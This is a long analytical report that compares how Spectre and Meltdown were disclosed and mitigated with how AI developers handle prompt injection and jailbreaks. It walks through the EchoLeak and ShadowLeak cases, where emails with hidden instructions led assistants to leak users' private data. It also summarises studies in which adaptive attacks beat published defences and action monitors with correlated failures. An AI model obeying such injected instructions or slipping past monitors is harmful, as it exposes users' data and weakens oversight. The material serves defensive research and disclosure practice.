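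At the Senate hearing in July 2018, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication. Joyce Kim of Arm told the same hearing that Arm had also notified the government (MeriTalk, 2018), which is hard to reconcile with Thune's statement. Intel declined to send a witness. The senators were angriest that some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known before the US government did. Thune acknowledged that telling Huawei was "perhaps necessary", since it makes products that needed the fixes. Manion doubted that anyone could have kept the information out of China.

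Cloud providers were among the businesses with the most to fear from the attacks, but the smaller ones had no advance warning. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known about the flaws for months, while smaller competitors found out from the news. Six of these competitors, including DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH, quickly began sharing what they knew, and others joined them. Exoscale was one of the companies that joined, and its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* blames "Intel's poor communication" for leaving providers with little means to prepare.

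### Why the vendors kept the circle small

Intel gave the House committee a coherent defence of its decision to tell only companies that could help make, test or deploy fixes. These included some of its customers, because Intel sells components and relies on computer makers and cloud providers to get updates to users. Intel argued that telling anyone else would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any faster. It said it had also planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak came first.

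The committee had asked about hospitals, power companies and other critical infrastructure. Intel replied that industrial control systems were probably at low risk, because most don't run software from strangers. This was a fair point about the attacks known at the time. Intel added that telling the operators early would not have sped up the fixes. That may be true, but operators also have to test a fix before they install it on equipment that must not fail. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter in which Thune and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, made this objection. CERT/CC's guide for people handling disclosures adds that coordinators who hear late have to write their advice in a hurry and may get it wrong, and gives Meltdown and Spectre as its example.

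It is also unclear who was responsible for deciding whom to tell. Linton said that the chip makers "owned the embargo", while the companies told Congress that Project Zero had set it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* describes Google's position as that of a neutral party that reports flaws to vendors and leaves further notifications to them. AMD had followed Google's deadline. Arm pointed out that it designs processors but doesn't make them, and had worked with its own customers. Each position is reasonable, but together they meant that nobody had the job of checking who hadn't been told, a job an outside coordinator would have had.

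### What the hurried patches broke

Manion gave the Senate a partial list of problems that the first fixes caused:

- Intel's microcode updates made some machines unstable.
- Microsoft's updates stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting.
- Some antivirus programs stopped working on Windows, which also affected whether those computers would receive later security updates.
- Some Lenovo machines running the SUSE version of Linux became inoperable.
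- Dell systems behaved unpredictably, and a widely used program for connecting to office networks could no longer connect.

The worst case was Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, which mistakenly let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Meltdown itself allowed only reading, so for a while some customers who had installed the update were worse off than those who hadn't.

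The leak was only partly to blame for this, since it shortened the companies' seven months by just six days. Manion blames the complexity of processors and operating systems as well as the lack of time. Companies that joined late had far less than seven months, and secrecy limited both the number of people who could test the patches and the kinds of machine they could test them on.

The patches had these side effects and also slowed computers down, so Manion advised users to consider carefully whether they needed them. Cloud providers clearly needed them, but individual users might gain little. Manion said operators of safety-critical systems should not install anything without significant testing.

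### Three rounds of notification

Manion still called the process "reasonably successful". Competitors cooperated, and the largest vendors protected many of their users quickly. Manion thought the vendors had followed accepted practice but gone too far in trying to prevent a leak.

Manion's alternative is to disclose the flaw in three rounds that follow the supply chain. The first goes to the companies that make the faulty component and can change it, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm. The second goes to companies that build on the component and have to issue their own fixes, such as Microsoft, Apple and other makers of operating systems. The third, which is rarely necessary, goes to large cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government response teams, which can't write the fix but have to install it or explain it to others.

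Each round of notification makes a leak more likely, so an embargo that includes more people needs to be shorter. This suggests telling people in stages, with the largest group told only shortly before the public. A coordinator may also have to hold back from telling a vendor that refuses to keep secrets for long. The timing still takes judgement. Microsoft has a programme that warns governments of vulnerabilities five days before publication, but Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days early, so such a warning would have come too late.

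CERT/CC normally tells more organisations about a vulnerability than the chip makers did. Manion knew of a few leaks from those organisations over three decades and tens of thousands of cases, and was comfortable with that trade-off. This record is encouraging, but very few of those cases can have been as valuable to an attacker as Spectre. Manion also thought that a case this big was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo, however few people knew, which is a better argument for keeping the embargo short.

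The companies seem to have accepted some of the criticism. Thune noted at the hearing that when researchers found new variants in 2018, several companies told the US government more than a month before publication.

### Finding someone to tell about a model

Suppose a researcher finds a new way to phrase instructions so that several companies' models obey them when they appear in a web page. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to reports of such flaws. They compared 12 AI flaw-reporting systems, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting for software.

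Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a form for security reports, but each form covers only that company's own systems. The forms ask for different things. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53. Someone who wants to warn every affected company has to find and complete a form for each. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers asked them multiple times where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and that the answer was often several places at once. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the developers' reporting channels existed, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

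A developer that receives a report is also unlikely to pass it on to competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do this, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Developers may share more in private, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But on the available evidence, AI companies are in roughly the same position as the chip makers in the summer of 2017, when each had the report and they barely spoke to one another.

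Longpre and colleagues built a tool in response, also called FLARE-AI. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as 6 required fields, and chooses which of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases to send it to. The tool produces reports in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm, following a broad definition that several of the same researchers proposed in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the tool.

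This should remove much tedious work, though nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending the same report to ten companies doesn't make them agree on what to do or when to publish. Somebody has to bring them together, as happened when the chip makers met in November 2017. CERT/CC already does this for software that several vendors share, and it publishes after 45 days unless the parties agree on another date. Its form also accepts reports about AI systems, so AI developers wouldn't need to create a new institution.

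### Reports that no company accepts

Even a report that reaches the right company may fall outside its rules on what it accepts. Google sorts attacks that use prompts into four categories, but its programme for security reports accepts only three and sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere. Anthropic has offered payments for finding flaws in its models' safety training, but only to researchers it invites. In a statement quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), Microsoft says that it passes on outside reports that "meet our triage bar". Longpre and colleagues cite a study of AI vendors' policies which found that many vendors had no clearly defined reporting channel.

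Such limits make sense for a company that wants reports its engineers can act on, but they work badly for a weakness that arises from how two companies' products work together. When an assistant leaks data after reading a malicious email, the model's developer can answer that the application gave the model too much access, while the company that built the application can answer that the model should have ignored the email. Both are partly right, and both may reject the researcher's report.

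Thacker advises bug hunters never to title a report simply "Prompt Injection Vulnerability". A title such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent" names something that the application's developer can stop. But this can obscure the technique that fooled the model, which may work on every other application that uses the model. It would be better for a researcher to report the harm to the company that runs the application, and separately report the technique to the developers of all the models it works on, or to a coordinator.

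### EchoLeak and the CVE catalogue

The security industry tracks vulnerabilities through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each one a number. Spectre and Meltdown received three numbers between them. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, is numbered CVE-2025-32711.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a case in which the security company Aim Security found that an attacker could email someone instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later read the email, it retrieved other data from the user's organisation and put it into a web request that the attacker could see. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although both agreed that an attacker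 needed no special access and no action from the user. Such a large difference suggests that the scoring system doesn't yet fit this kind of weakness well.

Microsoft titled the entry "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which names the harm and the product but not the method. The title of a scholarly case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), does name the method and calls the attack the first real-world "zero-click prompt injection exploit". Microsoft's title suits a product catalogue and is accurate, since Microsoft fixed a leak in Copilot. But someone who read only that title wouldn't learn that other companies' assistants might have the same problem.

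In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. A malicious email contained hidden instructions to find private information in the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August.

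Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning, from 2020 and 2023. They must be using a narrow definition, since EchoLeak has an entry too, but AI developers make little use of the catalogue. One reason is that a CVE entry mainly helps customers check whether they have installed a fix. Customers of a hosted service such as Copilot have nothing to install and often can't tell which version they are using. An entry is still useful as a public record, especially to other developers who want to know which kinds of attack have worked.

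### How long to wait and how much to publish

An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure* contrasts Spectre with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. Heartbleed was urgent but simple to fix, because developers only had to update the library and distribute the new version. A full fix for Spectre would have required chip makers to redesign their processors and customers to replace the old ones. Rather than keep the flaw secret until then, the chip makers waited for partial mitigations that they could release together.

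The same rule seems right for language models. A developer can ask researchers for time to close a particular leak, which took OpenAI about two months or less with ShadowLeak, but it can't reasonably ask them to stay silent until somebody solves prompt injection. Secrecy about the general weakness would also protect nobody, because anyone can already read about prompt injection and jailbreaks. Before January 2018, by contrast, very few people knew that speculative execution could leak data in this way.

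*ADVERSA* (2026) reports on jailbreaks that worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by presenting harmful requests as academic work, a simulation or an operational need. It withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they would help attackers more than readers. None of the three companies was notified before publication, because this type of jailbreak was already well known.

Withholding the prompts from the public was sensible, but not sending them to the affected companies is harder to defend. A company may know about a type of jailbreak without knowing that its current model is vulnerable to a particular version of it, and the exact prompts would let it check. Sending them would have taken little effort and wouldn't have required an embargo. Researchers can publish the type of attack and how often it worked, while giving the working examples only to developers.

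Some developers publish such findings themselves. In its statement in *Unmitigated?*, Microsoft cites two jailbreak techniques, Crescendo and Skeleton Key, as cases where it publicly shared information about a new risk and how to reduce it. Publishing informs competitors and customers at the same time, so nobody has to decide whom to tell early.

### Reaching those who build on the model

Manion's three rounds carry over to language models fairly well.

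| Round | Spectre and Meltdown | A weakness shared by several models |
|---|---|---|
| Those who can change the component | Intel, AMD and Arm | Developers of the affected models |
| Those who build on it | Makers of operating systems and virtualisation software | Companies that build assistants and agents on the models |
| Those who must protect large numbers of people | Large cloud providers, infrastructure operators, government response teams | Organisations that give agents access to sensitive data, government response teams |

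AI developers have a major advantage over chip makers because they run many of their models on their own servers. They can change a model for every customer at once, without first confidentially telling thousands of companies about a weakness. Such a fix also reaches small companies like Exoscale as soon as large ones.

Companies that build on a model also need to hear about attacks, because only they can decide, for example, that their assistant should stop loading images from unknown websites. They can't rely on the model's developer to know how they have set up their products. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the exact version of a model and which product someone used it through, because the same Claude model may be available on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's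 name.

Models that anyone can download are closer to the processor case. A developer can release an improved version but can't update the copies people already have, and may not know who has them. Public notice may be the only way to reach those users. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the weaknesses that spread through modified versions of a model.

### A leaked embargo in October 2026

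In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, tested how well embargoes hold up when attackers have AI. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Unlike Spectre or prompt injection, they were ordinary bugs that a patch could remove.

The security firm Calif found out how to exploit the PHP flaws during an AI-assisted audit under an OpenAI programme (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). PHP's maintainers took serious notice in August and planned to publish their fixes on Thursday 22 October. On 20 October, an anonymous post and screenshots of the attack tool spread online, and then a security company publicly confirmed the flaws were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says the team brought the release forward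 by a day because of this.

Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker may have heard about them from someone included in the embargo or found them independently, perhaps with AI. Either way, the embargo was no longer protecting everyone, even though it had lasted only about two months.

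The software company Chainguard shipped the fixes to its customers before the agreed date, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that shipping early was wrong. Amazon's record of a single attempted attack gives Lorenc's argument some support, but it is weak evidence that attacks were common. Releasing a fix early also puts everyone else at risk, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, much as outsiders did with the Linux patches in 2017. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass attacks on PHP began shortly after the official release.

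Website operators therefore had very little time, and InfoQ describes many of them spending the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update. Hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution or to install the update. Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the feared wave of mass break-ins was largely averted. The embargo deserves some credit, since it leaked only after the patches were nearly ready.

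AI makes Manion's advice both more important and harder to follow. If attackers can exploit a patch within hours, operators need more warning before it comes out. But if attackers can also find the flaw themselves or exploit a leak immediately, a long embargo that includes many parties is more dangerous than it was in 2017. A short warning that tells operators to be ready on a certain day, without describing the flaw, avoids some of this conflict.

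The delay before August may have mattered more than the leak. An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew then how to use it to run code. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix and that work on it stalled repeatedly over months. AI developers make a similar judgement whenever they close a prompt injection report because the attack does no serious harm. They need to review the report again when the assistant gets a new tool.

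## Combining partial mitigations

A company that can't remove a design-level weakness can still make attacks on it fail more often. Chip makers and AI developers have both done this by combining mitigations, none of which is enough alone. A combination works better when each mitigation stops attacks that the others miss.

### What each processor mitigation blocks

Kernel page-table isolation is the main software defence against Meltdown. Page tables list the memory a program can address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*, Linux now keeps two sets of tables. The processor uses a set that leaves out almost all of the kernel while an ordinary program runs, and switches to the full set whenever the kernel runs. Meltdown can't read memory that the current tables don't list. The processor needs a little kernel data to make the switch, so that data stays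 exposed. Isolation doesn't protect against Spectre, which uses only permitted reads.

Retpolines are Google's defence against Spectre variant 2. They replace each vulnerable branch with a return, the instruction that normally takes a program from a function back to the code that called it. The processor uses a separate record to predict where returns will go. The retpoline sets up that record so that any speculation stays in an endless loop until the processor knows the real destination.

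The survey *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018, updated 2019) reports that Intel chips from the Skylake generation onwards go back to the vulnerable predictor when their record of returns runs out. Intel therefore advised operating systems to fill the record with harmless addresses whenever the kernel takes over. This protects against attacks from another program but not from within the same one.

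Intel and AMD also issued microcode that gives operating systems three controls over branch prediction. The first keeps ordinary programs from influencing the processor's predictions while the kernel runs. The second keeps two programs that share a processor core from influencing each other's predictions. The third wipes the record of branch destinations so that earlier code can't influence predictions for the code that runs next. All three apply only to branches whose destination varies, so they don't stop the first version of Spectre. Trujillo and Yan's 2026 attack also bypassed the third control.

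A programmer can stop the first version by putting a speculation barrier after a vulnerable check, which makes the processor wait for the result before going on. Putting barriers after every branch would effectively turn off branch prediction, so developers try to add them only where a wrong guess could leak something. Microsoft's compiler adds barriers where it finds code patterns known to be dangerous, but Kocher, who had led the Spectre paper, found that it missed many exploitable places.

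Browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can use and added random variation, so that a page couldn't easily tell a fast read from a slow one. But a page can build its own clock in many ways. Chrome disabled a memory-sharing feature that made this easy, then restored it once the browser could keep each site in a separate process.

### What the patches missed

Canella's team sorted Spectre defences into three groups. Some interfere with the side channel, for example by making timers coarser. Others stop or restrict speculation, using retpolines, microcode controls or barriers. The rest keep secrets out of reach, for example by putting each website in its own process. The team considered defences against a single side channel unreliable, because an attacker can switch to a different one.

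They also classified the attacks by which part of the processor each one exploited and how the attacker prepared that part, then looked for untried combinations. They found six variants that earlier work had overlooked. Four were new ways of mistraining a branch predictor for Spectre. For example, an attacker could train the predictor on a different branch that the processor confuses with the victim's, because the predictor uses only part of each branch's address.

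The other two attacks were variants of Meltdown. One bypassed a feature of Intel chips that lets a program lock parts of its own memory. The other bypassed a bounds-checking instruction on Intel chips and also on AMD chips, which had resisted the original Meltdown.

Some attacks still worked on fully patched machines. Canella and colleagues ran one Meltdown-type attack on an AMD chip, three on each of three Intel chips, and another on a server rented from Amazon. None of these attacks let a program read the kernel's memory, and the team concluded that the patches stopped attacks across the boundary between programs and the kernel. Intel's hardware fix also worked, since the original Meltdown attack failed on a new chip even with page-table isolation switched off.

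Barriers were less effective. On Intel and Arm chips, the team could still leak data past a barrier through a different side channel, the small cache that stores recent address lookups. They saw no leak from code protected by speculative load hardening, in which the compiler makes each memory read depend on whether the processor guessed correctly. However, they warned that their experiment might have missed a way round it.

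Finding the code that needs protection is also difficult. In April 2018, a tool that Linux developers used to search the kernel flagged 736 places that might be vulnerable to the first version of Spectre. By then, the developers had protected about 15 places. The tool raises many false alarms, so most of the 736 may have been harmless, but somebody had to check each one. About a year later, the developers had protected around 120 places. Canella and colleagues also found 13 places where developers had added protection and then removed it, which suggests that even kernel experts weren't sure what needed fixing.

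Page-table isolation did not require this work because a single change covers the whole kernel. But the second version of Spectre has needed repeated changes. Oracle's guide to it, written several years after 2018, opens with a list of 21 terms for its variants, the mitigations and the processor parts involved.

### Layers around a language model

Most of the processor mitigations deal with different attacks, so page-table isolation, for example, doesn't back up retpolines. The defensive layers around a language model overlap much more, since they are meant to stop the same injection at different points.

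The earliest place to apply a mitigation is the model's training. Developers show the model conversations in which instructions conflict and train it to follow the source with more authority, an idea from 2024 known as the instruction hierarchy. Among the versions researchers have tried, StruQ trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would if the injection weren't there. SecAlign gives the model pairs of responses, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Every application built on the model benefits. But the model learns from a sample of attacks, and an attacker may use one that the sample didn't contain.

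Developers can also mark outside text as data. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text and tells the model how to treat each. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to remind the model of it. Both methods need few resources and no training, but they depend on the model following the markers or the reminder, which injections are designed to prevent.

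Classifiers are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. An input classifier checks what goes into the main model, and an output classifier checks what comes out. A company can add or update one without changing the main model. But many successful injections read like routine office notes, so a classifier that blocked all of them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

Monitoring comes last, when an agent is about to act. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a typical arrangement in which 174 fixed rules search each proposed action for dangerous patterns and language models acting as judges decide whether to allow it. The monitors receive only the action, not the email or web page that led to it, so rewording the email doesn't help an attacker unless it also changes the action. The monitors can still miss a harmful action that looks ordinary, and an attacker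 who controls the action's wording can try to use it to fool the judges.

Monitoring of this kind does little against jailbreaks, because the harm is usually in the model's answer. The last layer of defense against jailbreaks is an output classifier.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers have usually tested these layers with a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

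| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

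For most of the 12 defenses, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. On a standard set of test tasks for agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks on the same tasks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three.

These figures show how often a persistent attacker eventually gets in, not that 95% of attempts succeed, because each successful attack was the result of a search. The two measures differed widely in a public competition in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Yet a talk on the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that attackers compromised every agent.

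A static test therefore gives some idea of how a product will cope with people who copy old attacks, but very little idea of how it will cope with a determined attacker. According to NIST, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed new ones for it. Canella and colleagues had similarly found that a patched processor could resist the published attack and still leak data to a variant.

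There are reasons to discount the worst numbers a little. Nasr's team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when testing classifiers, let the attacker see the confidence score after each attempt. A company can hide that score and suspend accounts that keep triggering alarms. The team used different tasks for different defences, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The team still considered classifiers worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

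On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, but human attackers collectively succeeded in every case. Newer models are also vulnerable. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

### Does training on more attacks help?

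Nasr and colleagues wrote that training a model on a fixed list of attacks had failed, as it had for image classifiers years earlier. Generating new attacks during training, against the current version of the model, had worked for image classifiers.

Later results for language models support this. *SecPO* (2026) describes a model trained on strong, automatically generated attacks. With 800 attempts per task, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for MetaSecAlign. An attacker with that lower success rate can still do a lot of harm. AI companies use similar methods on a bigger scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes software that learns to attack the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses it finds. *GPT-Red* (2026) extends automated generation of training attacks to a far larger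 and more varied range of scenarios.

However, a larger supply of attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. The study ran each tool against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks, then trained a copy of the model on every injection that worked. PISmith looked like the better tool because it broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

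The team then tested both trained copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the injection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. He's team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings.

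*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen model. Both trained copies were therefore much safer than the unprotected model. Training on the bigger collection still helped, but less than training on the smaller one.

Even that rests mainly on one setting, where 47.5% against 27.5% is a difference of eight tasks out of 40. In the other two settings where PISmith did worse, the differences were one task and two tasks, and in the setting where it did better, the difference was one task. For the second model, the tools also collected almost equal numbers of injections, 1,783 and 1,671, so those runs hardly test the effect of quantity.

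The proposed explanation is more convincing than these counts. Once an attack tool finds one trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can be rewarded for repeating that trick in new words. Both tools are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

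He and colleagues checked this by having a language model describe how each injection worked. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies accounted for a separate group of attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. Their own tool, which earns extra reward for new strategies, reached about 0.60. The measure is rough because it relies on a language model to judge which strategies are the same, but the gap is wide.

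Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks against agents that He's team trained with the full PIPETTE method. The method also changed how the agents learned from the attacks, so this result can't be attributed to variety alone.

Li and Zhao (2026) found in *The Autonomy Tax* that training agents to resist injections made them worse at their work and still didn't stop sophisticated attacks. The results from SecPO and PIPETTE suggest that better training can avoid much of both problems, but no version has reliably reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to zero.

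### Three layers that each stop 90%

Companies stack several layers of defense in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all of them is the product of the shares each one misses.

Suppose a developer has three layers and tests each with the same 10,000 injections. Each layer stops 90%. If the failures are independent, the second misses 100 of the 1,000 that got past the first, and the third misses 10 of those 100, so the three together let through 0.1%.

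Now suppose all three layers miss the same 1,000 injections. The combination lets through 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Somebody who tested the layers one at a time could not tell the two systems apart.

Even a modest overlap has a large effect. If 500 of the injections get past every layer, and each layer's other 500 misses are independent, only one or two others will get past all three. The total is about 501, or 5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer that also missed those 500 would hardly change the total.

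Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two layers that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of only 0.1 therefore nearly doubles the leak, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

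Yang measured how much the failures of real layers overlap, using 560 agent actions that a monitor should have blocked. Two language model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules combined with one judge missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts.

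Yang calculated that a second judge was worth less than half an extra layer, while rules plus a judge were worth about two full layers. Using judges from different companies made little difference. This may be because language models tend to find the same actions hard to assess, though Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap in their errors came from that difficulty and how much from some other shared flaw.

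A layer's own score can also improve without improving the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count of misses, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

This is a good argument for mixing fixed rules with language models, but the fixed rules missed 53% of a set of actions from areas the original rules didn't cover. Yang also didn't test against an adaptive attacker, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

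### How to find out whether layers fail together

The developer in the example needs to run every attack through every layer, even after one layer has blocked it, and measure the share that gets past all of them. The product's ordinary logs won't show what the later layers would have done, because a working product usually stops at the first block. If the share that gets past every layer is close to the product of the layers' separate miss rates, the layers are roughly independent on those attacks. If it is close to the miss rate of the best layer, the other layers are missing nearly all the attacks that the best one misses.

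The developer should also run the attacks with no defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on a small open model, Vicuna-7B, using the same 800 prompts for each. With four of the seven, the response was almost always identical to the unprotected model's. Without that comparison, these four would have appeared to share a weakness, when in fact they had almost no effect.

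A high block rate can also be misleading. On a second model, which refuses more readily, one detector blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely improved safety, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Finally, someone has to test the assembled system by attacking it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six of their safeguards, 47% of attacks should have succeeded, based on the results for each safeguard alone. An attacker who targeted the combination succeeded 57% of the time. The best single safeguard let through 65% of attacks, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as expected.

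The seventh safeguard, a classifier, let through 3% of attacks written by one kind of software, which made the others seem unnecessary. But a language model that rewrote its own prompts got through 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the attempts. A test with only one type of attacker would have missed this difference. The experiments covered only jailbreaks on small, old models, so the percentages won't carry over to current products, but the same mistakes are possible with any set of layers.

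A developer would need about 3,000 attacks without a single success to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be around 3%. The attacks would also have to be different from one another, and He's results suggest that an automated tool may produce thousands of versions of only a few.

Even if the true success rate of an attack is only 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting how often one account can try helps with jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. It helps less with indirect injection, because the attacker can spread the attempts across many web pages and inboxes.

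## Limiting what a successful attack can reach

Layers of defence make attacks on a design-level weakness fail more often, but an attacker who can keep trying will probably get through. Containment prepares for this by limiting what a hijacked program can steal or damage. Google took this approach to Spectre in its Chrome browser in 2018, after its engineers tried to block the attack in software and concluded that they couldn't. AI developers are now applying similar ideas to prompt injection, with more difficulty.

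### Why Chrome's engineers gave up on blocking Spectre

Before 2018, Chrome often ran several websites in the same process, which is a running program with its own area of memory. The operating system and the hardware keep processes apart, but within a process, only Chrome's software checks kept one site's code away from another site's data. An attacker could force a victim's site to share a process with a malicious page by embedding one in the other.

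Engineers who worked on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, tested how well those checks stood up to Spectre. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) report that they could write code that read any memory in its own process. They believe this is possible in most programming languages that give programs access to a clock. Even with an imprecise clock, their JavaScript version read more than ten bytes per second.

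Making clocks less precise did not stop the attack, because an attacker can amplify a tiny timing difference until a coarse clock can detect it. Speculation barriers at every branch slowed a standard JavaScript benchmark by a factor of 2.8. Another method slowed programs less. It changed any position beyond the end of a list to zero, even while the processor was acting on a wrong guess, but it protected only checks on list positions.

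The team found no workable software defence against Spectre variant 4, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier instruction has finished writing to it. Dealing with just one part of it might have taken years of compiler work. Existing protections were also easy to lose, and one engineer accidentally removed some while making V8 faster.

Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that no known software mitigation was comprehensive and that Chrome had to assume hostile code could read everything in the process it ran in.

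### Giving each website its own process

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome to give each website its own process on desktop computers. If a malicious page embeds a bank's page, the two run in separate processes and Chrome combines them on the screen. A trusted part of the browser also withholds many of the data files that one site requests from another. A malicious page can still use Spectre to read its own process, but that process contains little data belonging to anyone else. Slides from a talk on the project, Oskov's *Site Isolation* (2019), give the aim as keeping "data worth stealing out of attacker's process".

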